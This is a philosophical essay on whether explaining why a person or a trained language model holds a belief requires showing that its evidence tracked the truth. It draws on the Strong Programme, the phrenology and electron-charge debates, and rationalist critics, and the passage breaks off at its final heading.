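# Does explaining why a learned system holds a belief require showing that its evidence tracked the truth?

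## The question, the terms and an example of two models

To explain a belief is to say why someone holds it. Historians explain why physicians once trusted bloodletting, and sociologists explain why a laboratory took up one theory and dropped another. Such an account is a causal explanation, which identifies what led someone to a belief, whatever the belief's merits. Philosophers who work in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief, try instead to work out which beliefs people are right to hold. According to an old objection, causal explanation depends on this second task, because "she believes it because she saw the evidence" explains nothing until someone shows that evidence of that sort tracks the truth. Whoever shows this has to rely on another belief, which also needs explaining.

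Philosophers first had this argument about people, but it applies equally to learned systems, which are computer programs that get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The causes of a person's belief are spread over a lifetime, and most are lost. The developers of a language model can in principle keep every text it was trained on and save its entire internal state, so the causes of any belief it has are unusually open to inspection. A "belief" here means an internal state that represents a claim as true and guides what the system says or does. Whether models have such states is disputed.

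### Three questions in one

Someone who asks why S believes a claim p may want to know what caused the belief, what reasons S has for it, or whether S is right to hold it.

Philosophers of action draw a similar division. According to *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a normative reason favours an action, a motivating reason is one for which the agent acts, and some other reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating the agent. For example, a finance minister has a normative reason to introduce a sugar tax if it would reduce child obesity, but a corrupt minister's motivating reason might be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The entry mostly sets aside reasons for belief, but the division applies to them with little change.

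A cause of a belief need not be a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* includes an example from Alvin Plantinga. You see Sylvia, get flustered, drop your tea and scald your leg, and so come to believe that your leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia is one of the causes of this belief, but it is not evidence that your leg hurts.

Having a reason for a belief is also different from believing for that reason. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones, which does not make the belief false. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation, and most of them analyse it as some form of causation. Keith Lehrer tests that analysis with a much-discussed case. A lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because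 of a card reading. He then finds a complicated and correct argument for the same conclusion, but the crime is so horrible that the argument alone could not convince him, and he keeps the belief only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, but Alvin Goldman, who imagined the lawyer holding the belief only because of the cards, thought it plainly could not.

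The remaining question is whether S is right to hold the belief, that is, whether the belief is justified. Epistemologists disagree about what justification depends on. Many have held that it depends only on what is accessible to the believer's own mind. Reliabilists hold that it depends on the process that produced the belief, which the believer may know nothing about. Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that some find it disconcerting that, on this view, two people can be alike "from the inside", with all the same experiences, while only one has a justified belief.

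### Evidence, reliability and tracking the truth

Evidence for p is anything that bears on whether p is true, such as a test result, a witness's word or a sentence in a report. A process of forming beliefs is reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in the circumstances where people use it. Goldman's version requires a high ratio of true to false beliefs across some relevant range of situations, and he thought looking for an exact threshold was a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets the required proportion of true beliefs well above one half, though not necessarily at one. A reliable process can therefore sometimes produce a false belief.

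Truth-tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. A good thermometer reads 98 when the temperature is 98 degrees, and would read something else if the temperature were different. There are three common ways to define this precisely.

S's belief that p is **sensitive** if, were p false, S would not believe p by the method S actually used. Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity as a condition on knowledge in 1981. For example, suppose you look out of the window and believe that there is a dog outside. Your belief is sensitive because you would not have formed it by looking if there had been no dog.

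A person's belief is **safe** if they could not easily have held it falsely. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock gives a simple example of an unsafe belief. A woman looks at a clock at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked a few minutes sooner, she would have falsely believed that it was noon.

The **likelihood ratio** of evidence E is P(E|p) / P(E|not-p), the probability of the evidence if p is true divided by its probability if p is false. In a murder mystery example from Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs. White with probability 5%, so the discovery that the victim was knifed has a ratio of 5 in favour of Plum over White.

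Sensitivity and safety are different conditions, though they are easily confused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses B(p) for "S believes p" and □→ for "if ... were true, ... would be true". In this notation, sensitivity is ¬p □→ ¬B(p), and Ernest Sosa's version of safety is B(p) □→ p. Each formula is the contrapositive of the other. In ordinary logic that would make them equivalent, but a conditional about what would have happened does not always imply its contrapositive. In David Lewis's example of a party, it may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he might have been glad to miss her.

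The difference matters most for sceptical possibilities. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is insensitive, because you would still hold it if you were one. It may still be safe, if no situation much like the actual one contains such vats. Defenders of safety disagree over how strict it should be. Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any close possibility, while Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few in the less close ones. Sensitivity and safety both began as conditions on knowledge, and a belief that meets either of them is true. Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can be false, so neither condition can serve as a theory of justification without changes.

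The likelihood ratio differs from both because it comes in degrees and applies directly to evidence. Barnes (2006), discussing Sherrilyn Roush's *Tracking Truth*, gives the underlying idea that e is evidence for h to the extent that e is likely if h is true and unlikely if h is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence has no bearing on h. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on h after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

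Showing that evidence "tracks the truth" is different from showing that it is reliable, meaning that it usually leads to true beliefs, and a believer might meet either standard without the other. Suppose that 95 of every 100 compounds in some family are toxic, and that a toxicologist calls every one of them toxic without examining it. He is right 95% of the time, but his verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 because he would have given it whether or not the compound was toxic. Now suppose that a test flags 95% of toxic compounds and only 5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 19. If it is used on 10,000 compounds, of which 100 are toxic, it flags 95 toxic compounds and 495 harmless ones. The test tracks toxicity well, but only about 16% of the beliefs based on a positive result are true. Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, finds a major difference here between tracking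 theories and process reliabilism. For her, the issue is whether likelihoods matter in their own right or only the probability that a belief is true given the evidence.

### The regress objection

With these terms in hand, the objection runs as follows.

1. To explain a belief is to say what led to it.
2. Citing evidence explains the belief only if someone shows that the evidence tracks the truth.
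3. Showing this relies on a further belief.
4. That further belief needs explaining in the same way.
5. So no explanation of a belief is ever finished.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Step 1 concerns the causes of a belief, while step 2 adds a requirement that seems to belong to the question of whether the believer is right. Anyone who accepts both has to say why an account of causes should meet that requirement. Step 2 also doesn't specify who must show that the evidence tracked the truth. It could be the believer, or the historian or engineer giving the explanation, and these people may know very different things.

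Step 3 is better supported than it may appear. Someone arguing that eyesight is reliable would naturally point to its record, but checking that record requires using eyesight. William Alston, who wrote at length on this difficulty, agreed with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid that the most fundamental question in epistemology is whether people are justified in trusting their basic sources of belief.

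Four views answer the objection, each by rejecting or amending one of its steps. Those who hold that causes explain beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true reject step 2, since both good and bad evidence can lead someone to a belief. Those who hold that good reasons are part of the explanation amend step 1. They say that a careful reasoner came to the belief partly because her evidence supported it, and that the explanation can stop there. Reliabilists amend step 2 to require only that the process be reliable, not that anyone show it is, and they make this a condition on justification rather than explanation. The fourth view starts from a believer who reflects on its own sources. Such a believer must already take those sources to be reliable, and that one belief also covers the source that produced it, so step 4 needs amending.

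Even if every step of the argument held, its conclusion might be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor, and few people consider this a flaw in arithmetic.

### Two models with the same weights

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model over a passage, compares its predictions with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Predicting the next word never involves checking a sentence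 against what it describes. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample answers and on answers that people or programs have scored, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing a passage. When training ends, only the weights remain. They carry the effects of the texts, but the model can reproduce only some passages word for word.

This example compares two hypothetical worlds. In the tested world, chemists tested a compound on cells and animals, found it toxic and published their reports. In the invented world, a firm made up the same reports, word for word, and the compound is harmless. The rest of the training text is also identical, including the order of the passages, and training starts from the same random numbers. A real fabrication would probably leave traces in the text, such as a correction or a reader's complaint, but the example assumes there are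 none. Training therefore runs the same computation in both worlds and produces two models with identical weights. Both models answer "toxic" when asked about the compound.

The example resembles a thought experiment that critics of reliabilism use in philosophy. They imagine a world in which a demon feeds people experiences exactly like ours, all of them false, and ask whether those people's beliefs are any less justified than ours. The sameness is easier to state for the two models because their files are identical, so swapping them would leave no sign in either world.

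The measures of tracking still distinguish the two models. Suppose, for illustration, that the chemists used the methods of the careful test above. The reports in the tested world then have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of toxicity. In the invented world the ratio is 1, because the firm would have written the same words whatever the compound was like. Sensitivity and safety both fail in the invented world because the belief is false. In the tested world the belief looks sensitive, since chemists who found no harm would have reported none, and a model trained on their reports would have answered differently.

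In a variant of this example, the firm invents its reports about a compound that, unknown to the firm, really is toxic. The model's belief is now true, but the ratio is still 1, and the model is right in the way that Russell's woman is right about the time. Yet the belief may count as safe. A compound's toxicity depends on its structure, so there may be no close possibility in which this one is harmless, and then the model could not easily have been wrong about it. Pritchard addresses a similar difficulty with truths that could not have been false, such as those of mathematics, by requiring that the same method should not easily lead to a false belief about some other proposition. The model's belief fails that stricter test if the firm could easily have written the same kind of report about a harmless substance.

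To find what an explanation of each model's belief must mention, we can work backwards from the answer. The weights produced the answer, training produced the weights, and the reports shaped the training. So far the explanation is the same for both models, and an engineer who wanted to know why either model answers "toxic" and not "harmless" might reasonably stop here. People are often in a similar position with their own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people who believe tigers are native to Asia cannot remember how they came to believe it, yet they seem justified in believing it.

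The two explanations differ one step further back, because chemists wrote one set of reports and a firm made up the other. This difference is itself causal. In the tested world, the compound's toxicity killed the cells, and the chemists saw this and wrote it down, so the toxicity is among the causes of the model's belief that the compound is toxic. Goldman's early theory of knowledge, as Beddor describes it, required this kind of connection between a fact and the belief in it. A causal explanation that goes back far enough will therefore mention the truth of the belief in the tested world, but not in the invented one, where there is no such truth. But anyone who gives this longer explanation has to believe that the chemists reported what they saw and that their tests detect toxicity, and step 3 of the objection applies to those beliefs as much as to the model's.

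## The view that causes explain beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true

An engineer can explain a belief without judging the chemists' tests by leaving the belief's truth out of the explanation. In the 1970s a group at the University of Edinburgh made this a rule for the sociology of science. David Bloor, who had trained in philosophy and experimental psychology, named it the Strong Programme. His colleagues were Barry Barnes, a sociologist who had been a research chemist, and Steven Shapin, a historian who had worked in genetics. Bloor told Briatte (2007, *Interview with David Bloor*) that they shared habits of mind from their scientific training and wanted a sociology of knowledge that looked for causes.

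Bloor's *Knowledge and Social Imagery* sets out four tenets, which Kusch quotes in full in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*. The tenet of causality requires sociologists to look for the conditions that bring a belief about, and Bloor adds that social causes will act together with other kinds of cause. Impartiality requires them to explain both true and false beliefs, and both rational and irrational ones. Symmetry requires them to use the same types of cause for beliefs of all these kinds. Reflexivity requires the same patterns of explanation to apply to sociology itself.

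One argument for these rules is that the truth of a claim cannot by itself explain a change in who believes it. The Earth went round the sun in both 1400 and 1700, but almost no one in Europe believed this in 1400, and most astronomers did by 1700. Something other than the truth of the claim must have changed, such as the instruments, the books or the people whom others trusted, and a historian has to find out what. In their 1982 essay *Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge*, Barnes and Bloor made the general point that the credibility of every belief needs explaining, whether the belief is true or false.

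This view conflicts with step 2 of the regress objection, which says that citing evidence explains a belief only if someone shows that the evidence tracks the truth. Physicians who trusted bloodletting saw many of their patients recover after being bled and concluded that the treatment worked. Many would have recovered anyway, so the recoveries were poor evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1. Yet they help explain why physicians trusted bloodletting. If step 2 were right, a historian could not cite them to explain the belief, because no one can show that they tracked the truth. The historian does have to show that physicians saw the recoveries and took them as evidence, but that is a claim about the physicians, not about what bloodletting does to the body.

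The historian relies on letters and casebooks, and a reader who distrusts them will doubt that the explanation is correct. That doubt doesn't make the explanation incomplete, just as an investigator who traces a fire to a faulty heater need not also explain how the heater became faulty. A sociologist could go on to explain why the historian believes the casebooks, as reflexivity allows, though some critics argue that a programme applied to itself refutes itself.

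Many critics took the Strong Programme to mean that evidence has no influence on scientists. Bloor told Briatte that this reading was indefensible. He also denied that he or his colleagues had ever considered all beliefs equally valid. He said that symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs, and that a rule for explaining both already assumes that some beliefs are true and others false. He was a relativist in that he denied that any knowledge is absolute, meaning certain, complete and beyond revision.

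Kreimer quotes Bloor making a bolder claim about evidence, that the evidential and the social are not different kinds of thing. A model of classification that Bloor took from the philosopher Mary Hesse, which Kusch summarises, helps explain this claim. People learn words from examples that others point out, then extend them to new cases that seem similar. Often they can do this in more than one way. Whales live in the sea, as fish do, and suckle their young, as mammals do, so observing whales did not settle whether to call them fish or mammals. Observers also had to consider which of their other generalisations about fish and mammals to keep, and what other speakers would accept. Bloor concluded that experience and convention both contribute to every piece of knowledge, including knowledge that is true.

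If he was right, no one can separate the part of a scientist's belief that came from the evidence from the part that came from her community, and ask a sociologist to explain only the second. But the whale example supports a more modest conclusion. Someone can know all about a whale's lungs and milk whichever label she uses, so convention may have settled the label without changing the facts about whales. A further argument is needed to show that convention plays a comparable part in whether a compound kills cells.

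### Phrenology in Edinburgh

Shapin (1979), in *Homo phrenologicus*, applied the programme to the spread of phrenology. Phrenologists believed that the mind consists of about thirty inborn faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. They thought that a larger organ meant a stronger faculty and that the skull follows the shape of the brain, so they claimed to read a person's character from the surface of the head. Franz Joseph Gall, a Viennese physician, founded the doctrine, and his disciple Johann Spurzheim made it popular in Britain. According to Kaufman and Blomfield (2002), in *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society*, the Edinburgh lawyer George Combe became convinced after attending public debates in 1816 between Spurzheim and the anatomist John Gordon. Combe helped to found the city's phrenological society in 1820.

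Shapin wanted to explain why phrenology appealed to the city's rising middle class. On Kusch's account, he began with anthropologists, who had identified three interests that lead people in preliterate societies to gather knowledge of nature: predicting and controlling natural events, managing the social order, and making sense of their own situation. Shapin argued that the same interests sustained phrenology.

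The phrenologists were clearly curious about the brain. They studied its folds in detail, noticed that most of its mass consists of fibres, and were the first to recognise that grey and white matter have different functions. But most of them also belonged to classes that were gaining ground as trade and industry weakened the old aristocracy, and phrenology gave these classes arguments for the change. Philosophers had traditionally listed six faculties of mind. The phrenologists' much longer list made a wide range of professions, and the division of labour among them, look natural. They held that people used one of the new faculties, conscientiousness, to compare their standing with that of others, which gave competition a basis in human nature. They also made the brain the organ of the mind. At the time, "spirit" was a metaphor for the governing elite and "hand" for the workforce, so bringing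 mind and body closer together weakened a contrast that had supported the old hierarchy.

Shapin's account helps explain why members of the Edinburgh bourgeoisie, as a group, tended to prefer phrenology to other theories of the mind, but not why Combe accepted it when some other lawyer did not. It also allows evidence and argument to be among the causes, since Shapin includes the phrenologists' interest in prediction, and Combe changed his mind after hearing a debate.

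Shapin took no position on whether phrenology was true. The phrenologists were right about the fibres and wrong about reading character from the skull, and the same social interests help explain why they accepted the theory that contained both claims. An account that met the demand in step 2 would have to divide the theory, citing the phrenologists' evidence for the correct parts, where someone can show that the evidence was good, and another kind of cause for the rest. This would be an odd way to describe people who accepted the theory as a whole and did not know which parts would last.

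Other historians doubted that Shapin had found the right causes. His earlier paper on the dispute, *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh* (1975), attributed the course of the conflict to its social context and the functions that ideas served there. Cantor (1975), in *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, accepted many of the historical details but denied that Shapin had explained the debate in social terms. *Hamilton on Phrenology* argues that the philosopher William Hamilton attacked phrenology in the late 1820s to advance his career, and that class conflict had little to do with it. Hamilton, a Whig, had lost a university chair to a Tory in 1820, and in 1836 he won the chair of logic against several rivals, including Combe.

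These criticisms matter for Shapin's history. A theory can suit a social class without that being why its members accept it, so explaining a belief by interests requires evidence that the interests made a difference. But the objection about Hamilton replaces one social cause with another and would be just as strong if phrenology had been true, so it doesn't support step 2.

### Millikan, Ehrenhaft and the electron

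Phrenology is a fairly easy case for the Strong Programme because so much of it was wrong. The early twentieth-century dispute between the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft is a harder case, because Millikan was right about the main point. He held that electric charge comes in equal units, each the charge of one electron, while Ehrenhaft held that smaller charges exist.

Millikan sprayed drops of oil into the space between two metal plates and watched them through a microscope. He worked out a drop's size and weight from the speed at which it fell. He then put a voltage across the plates, worked out the electric force on the drop from its change in speed, and used that force to calculate its charge. The charges were close to whole-number multiples of a single value, which physicists now put at about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Ehrenhaft measured small particles of metal and reported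 charges well below that value. The two men shared their data and, as Kusch notes, recalculated each other's results, but they continued to disagree.

Bloor discussed the case in his 1999 paper *Anti-Latour*. He accepted that Millikan "got it basically right" and that electrons helped to cause Millikan's belief in them. But electrons in Ehrenhaft's laboratory also helped to cause his disbelief. Bloor wanted to know why the two men responded differently. Since electrons were a common factor in both responses, he argued that in that sense the electron itself "drops out of the story".

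Bloor's argument depends on how contrastive explanation works. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, or why something happened in one case and not in another, we have to cite a difference between the two. Whether a cause belongs in the explanation therefore depends on the comparison. Suppose two friends eat the same oysters and only one of them falls ill. The oysters may well have made her ill, but they can't explain why she fell ill and her friend didn't, though an allergy might. The oysters are the obvious explanation for why she fell ill that evening and not the evening before, when she ate none.

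Tim Lewens objects to Bloor on this point. In *Realism and the strong program* (2005), published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, he argues that the four tenets are compatible with scientific realism if the realist is also a reliabilist, much as David Papineau had argued before him. But he rejects what he calls the restriction of explanatory contrasts. In his example, Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature of North American legend, is real and is hiding in a cave. Jim goes into the cave and sees the creature, while John sleeps outside. Only Jim believes that Bigfoot is in the cave, because only he has seen it there. Lewens thinks that scientific communities often differ in the same way, because one has come into contact with a part of the world that the other has not.

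Kusch replies by changing the story so that Jim and John both search the region around 1900 and neither sees Bigfoot. Jim finds some droppings and decides that Bigfoot left them. John examines the same droppings and attributes them to something else. Even if Bigfoot did leave the droppings, that cannot explain why only Jim believes in him, because both men examined them. Kusch considers this a closer match to the dispute over the electron, since Millikan and Ehrenhaft had each other's data and interpreted them according to different background beliefs and research traditions.

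The comparison is closest for the later part of the dispute, after the two physicists had exchanged results. Before that, one was timing oil drops and the other metal particles, and the difference in materials may explain part of their disagreement. For example, a physicist needs a falling particle's density to calculate its charge, so a wrong density gives a wrong charge.

### Which question each side is answering

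Nick Tosh raised a more general objection in two papers of 2006 and 2007. As Kusch presents it, Tosh's argument has three steps.

1. The fact that p can sometimes help to explain someone's true belief that p.
2. The fact that q can never help to explain a false belief that q, because there is no such fact.
3. So if scientists have any knowledge of the world, at least some true beliefs have a kind of explanation that false beliefs cannot have.

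Tosh concludes that no one can consistently accept both the Strong Programme and the existence of scientific knowledge. His example is J. J. Thomson, who believed that the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass was about 10¹¹ coulombs per kilogram (the accepted figure is 1.76 × 10¹¹). If we believe that electrons have always had this ratio, Tosh says, we will want a causal story that connects it to Thomson's belief. The fact need not come before the belief. Someone may know that it will rain tomorrow because the present state of the atmosphere causes both the belief and the rain.

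The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we should not explain why people believe p by saying that p is true. A scientist who came to believe in the Big Bang would have many reasons, but the truth of the theory would not be an additional one. Tosh replied that Hacking had confused explanation with justification. The theory's truth could not be one of the scientist's reasons, but it could be one of the causes of her belief. Tosh relied on the same distinction that the Edinburgh group used to set questions of truth aside.

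Bloor and Tosh are mostly answering different questions about Millikan. Bloor asks why Millikan believed in electrons when Ehrenhaft did not accept them as the smallest charges. To the extent that the two men had the same evidence, the electron does not explain why they disagreed. Tosh also wants to know how Millikan came to believe what he did, whatever Ehrenhaft thought. The electron's charge is a good explanation of why Millikan arrived at roughly the value he did rather than one half as large, because if the charge had been half as large, the drops would have moved differently and he would have calculated a smaller number. Lewens's example compares two people, as Bloor's does, but the people in it have seen different things. We can also ask, without comparing Jim to anyone, why he believes that the cave contains Bigfoot and not a bear, and Bigfoot is part of that answer too.

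Tosh thinks the electron also helps answer Bloor's question. In his view, Millikan and Ehrenhaft reached different conclusions because they set up their experiments differently, and no one can explain why the set-ups gave different results without assuming that electrons have the charge Millikan gave them. Kusch attributes the different conclusions to interpretation. Deciding between these views requires examining the history of the dispute, and the answer may well vary from one stage of it to the next.

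A developer could create both situations with language models. Suppose she trains one model on texts that include the chemists' reports and another on the same texts without them, and only the first answers "toxic". The reports explain the difference, and in the tested world so does the compound's toxicity. Now suppose that both models train on the reports but start from different random numbers, and only one answers "toxic". The toxicity led to the reports that both models trained on, so it can't explain why their answers differ. The developer has to look for the cause in the random starting numbers and how training changed them. She could make both comparisons in the invented world too, where the firm's reports would explain the difference in the first comparison just as well, even though no toxicity led to them.

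### Differential exposure to reality

Barnes and Bloor had already allowed for cases like Lewens's in their 1982 essay. They wrote that "any differential exposure to reality must be allowed for", along with any differences in the experience that people have sampled. In the cave, Jim's exposure to reality includes Bigfoot and John's does not, so by Barnes and Bloor's rule Bigfoot stays in the explanation. Lewens calls the passage a concession. Kusch finds this a little unkind and reads the passage as part of the position from the start. The dates partly support Kusch, because the passage appeared seventeen years before Bloor's remark about the electron and twenty-three years before Lewens's article. Bloor's position may have softened in other respects. *The social construction of social constructionism* (1994) argues that Bloor defends much weaker claims in the afterword to the second edition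 of his book than in the original tenets.

In the cave example, the facts that the belief is about help explain why someone holds it. The passage therefore rules out a strong version of the symmetry principle, on which such facts never help explain a belief.

The principle Bloor stated is weaker, since it requires only that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. Lewens himself thinks this is often right. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight. One looks into an ordinary room and correctly believes that it is a cube. The other looks into an Ames room, which is distorted but looks like a cube from the viewing point, and falsely believes the same. We can explain both beliefs in terms of light, eyes and brains, although the rooms differ. Ehrenhaft's mistake also had physical causes, including the behaviour of the particles he measured. Tosh is right that no fact about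 smaller charges could have been among them. The causes of true and false beliefs can therefore relate differently to what is believed, even when physical facts, training and social interests help to cause both. The symmetry principle survives Tosh's objection if it concerns only types of cause, but not if it also forbids mentioning that a belief was true.

Jeff Kochan defends a stricter rule. According to Kusch, he holds that sociologists studying belief in a thing may not use that thing to explain the belief. In the cave example, this would rule out citing Bigfoot to explain why Jim thinks he saw Bigfoot. The rule makes sense as a precaution, especially for a historian who doesn't know which side of a dispute was right, or who knows and might be tempted to treat the winner's success as inevitable. It is less convincing as a general ban. Sociologists of science question one claim at a time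 and take the rest of science for granted, so a study of Millikan's belief in electrons can refer to atoms and electric currents. If that study can cite atoms as causes, a historian with good evidence for electrons can reasonably cite electrons as causes in another study.

None of this restores step 2 of the regress objection. Lewens and Tosh show that a fact can be among the causes of a belief in it, but not that every explanation of a belief must include such a fact. Ehrenhaft's measurements help to explain why he believed in smaller charges, and we can say so while thinking that they misled him. The demand in step 2 does suit the narrower question of why a person's belief turned out to be right. To explain why Millikan found nearly the correct charge, and not just why he settled on some number, we have to say that his measurements varied with the charge that electrons really have.

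## The view that good reasons are part of the explanation

The philosophers whom Barnes and Bloor opposed thought that the quality of a scientist's reasons helps explain why she holds a belief, and not only why the belief turned out to be right. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this case to historians in his 1971 essay *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*. He said a historian should start from a theory of what makes one scientific choice better than another, and use it to write an "internal" history, in which each development follows from the evidence and problems of the day. Lakatos's own theory favoured research programmes that kept predicting unexpected facts. Politics, money and temperament belonged to an "external" history, which would explain whatever the internal one could not.

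Lakatos was willing to depart far from what people had thought. Niels Bohr may never have considered electron spin when he proposed his model of the atom in 1913. Lakatos said that a historian should include spin in Bohr's programme anyway, because it fitted the outline, and mention Bohr's omission only in a footnote. Such a history can show that a programme was worth pursuing, but it can't explain what Bohr believed in 1913 if it relies on an idea he never had, because that idea did not cause any of his beliefs.

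### Reasons as causes

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, held that sociologists may explain a belief only when its rational merits do not explain it. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, quotes this rule from Laudan's 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. According to Shahryari (2021), in *Boghossian on Constructivism about Rational Explanation*, Laudan argued that people come to their rational beliefs through reasons, which act as causes, while other beliefs come from such things as economic position or religious prejudice. Since the two kinds arise differently, he saw no ground for explaining them alike.

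Laudan's rule gives step 2 of the regress objection less support than it seems to. He judged theories by how well they solved problems, and doubted that successful theories are generally true. A historian who followed him would have to judge whether a belief was rational before explaining it, but would not have to show that the evidence for it tracked the truth.

Even the demand for rationality is hard to maintain. The recoveries that persuaded physicians to trust bloodletting were poor evidence, so under Laudan's rule, it seems that sociologists would have to explain their belief. According to Shahryari, W. H. Newton-Smith, another philosopher on the rationalist side, held that a person's reason belongs in the causal explanation of a belief even if it is a bad reason, and that sociology and psychology are needed only where no reasoning played a part. This seems right about the physicians,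 but it drops the requirement that a reason be good in order to explain a belief.

Paul Boghossian argued in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that exposure to the evidence can, in the right circumstances, explain by itself why someone believes something. He was opposing both the view that evidence never helps to explain a belief and the view that it helps but is never enough without social interests.

Boghossian's main argument against the first opponent is that a person's reasons are experiences and thoughts, and nothing prevents these from causing a belief. He adds that if reasons caused nothing, we could not distinguish a belief based on evidence from one based on prejudice. The opponent also could not claim any reason for his own view.

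The second opponent often appeals to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that a failed prediction does not show which assumption behind it was wrong. An astronomer who sees an unexpected point of light could revise her map of the sky or her theory of the telescope. If the evidence leaves both options open, something else must explain her choice. Boghossian replies that the evidence gives her better reason to revise the map, because people have tested telescopes many times on objects on Earth.

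Shahryari objects that neither opponent is the Strong Programme, because Bloor accepts that reasons can be sufficient to cause a belief. Bloor calls reasons social because, in his view, only a community's agreement settles what counts as correctly applying a rule, including a rule of logic. On this reading, Boghossian and Bloor could agree that the astronomer changed her map because of what she saw, but they would disagree about what makes her observation a reason to change it.

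Boghossian's phrase "by itself" also needs care, since an untrained visitor could look through the same telescope and learn nothing. But he can reasonably count the astronomer's training as one of the right circumstances. Either way, he has shown that evidence can explain a belief, but it doesn't follow that whoever gives the explanation must first show that the evidence was good.

### Good reasons and reasons taken as good

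Freedman criticizes the Strong Programme while sharing its relativism. She accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that all standards of rationality come from social life, but she thinks they are a distinctive kind of cause and that the symmetry principle hides this. She argues that "same type of cause" means almost nothing if it covers a grudge, a drug and a commitment to consistency.

One of Freedman's cases is a woman she knows, a Jehovah's Witness, who blamed herself after a man she had met at a bar raped her. Other survivors told her she was in no way responsible, but her religious community, which forbids drinking and flirting, held that she was. The woman had considered both views, and said the only rational explanation of what had happened was that she was to blame. Freedman concludes that we can't explain this belief without mentioning that the woman's community endorsed it as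 rational. In places Freedman says that such an endorsement can be the only reason someone holds a belief, but she later describes it as one factor among many. The later statement fits the case better, since the woman's upbringing and her need to make sense of the attack presumably mattered too.

The community's endorsement can explain the woman's belief even though the belief was false and the standards behind it were bad. She held it because she and the people around her took certain reasons to be good. Freedman herself rejects the idea that a belief's rationality is enough to explain it.

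In Freedman's other example, she glances out of the window one morning and, without reflecting, believes that there is a bird on the sill. The next day she recalls that she was wide awake, that the sun was out and that she heard the bird chirp, and she concludes that she formed the belief reliably. Freedman says that the explanation of the belief she now holds must include her commitment to standards of reliability. That is plausible if the check made a difference, for instance because she had begun to wonder whether she had dreamt it. If she would have gone on believing in the bird anyway, the check explains her confidence in defending the belief better than it explains the belief. In both versions, the explanation includes her judgement that her eyes were reliable, and that judgement could have been mistaken.

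Misleading evidence helps separate a good reason from one that someone takes as good. Suppose two toxicologists test different samples. Each gets a reading above the danger threshold and concludes that her sample is toxic. The first toxicologist's instrument is working properly, but dirt in the second's produced its reading. Each holds her belief because she saw a high reading and took it as a good sign of toxicity. Only the first reading tracked the truth, but that fact doesn't help explain why the first toxicologist formed her belief after seeing the reading.

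The second toxicologist did nothing irrational, however. Her evidence supported her conclusion, given what she knew, and happened to mislead her. So a defender of good reasons might give up on truth-tracking and say that evidential support is what explains. A mathematical proof is a useful test, because a proof either supports its theorem or fails to. Suppose a student reads a valid proof, takes it to be valid and accepts the theorem. If the proof had contained a mistake that she overlooked, she would have accepted the theorem all the same. In symbols,

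P(believes | takes it as valid, and it is valid) = P(believes | takes it as valid, and it is not).

Once we know that she thought the proof was valid, its actual validity makes her belief no more likely. Statisticians say that her thinking it valid screens off its actual validity from her belief.

But we can also ask why she accepted the proof as valid. Suppose she checks each step, and as a result accepts 90% of the valid proofs she reads and only 20% of the invalid ones. She is then 4.5 times as likely to accept a valid proof as an invalid one, and this proof's validity is part of why she accepted it. A classmate who never checks and accepts 90% of both kinds would have been just as likely to accept the proof if it were invalid, so its validity does not explain his belief.

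Laudan was therefore right that good reasons can explain a belief because they are good, when the believer can tell good reasons from bad. Anyone who offers this explanation must show that the reasons were good and that the believer could tell. But not every explanation of a belief has to meet this requirement. A historian who says only that the student read the proof and found it convincing has still explained her belief.

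Some accounts of what it is to base a belief on evidence rely entirely on how the believer sees the relation between the two. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Kevin McCain's work on evidence contrasts causal accounts with "doxastic" ones, which connect a person's belief to her evidence through a further belief about how they are related. That further belief can be false, as when a student misses a mistake in a proof.

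It is much harder to separate good reasons from reasons we take to be good when the reasons are our own. The philosopher Ward Jones discusses a claim, made by several others, that people can't keep a belief once they accept certain explanations of why they hold it. I would find it hard to keep a belief if I became convinced that considerations of truth had nothing to do with it. This may be part of why Step 2 is appealing. We each expect our own evidence to be good, and we can easily turn that expectation into a rule for explaining other people's beliefs.

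### Nothing else to think

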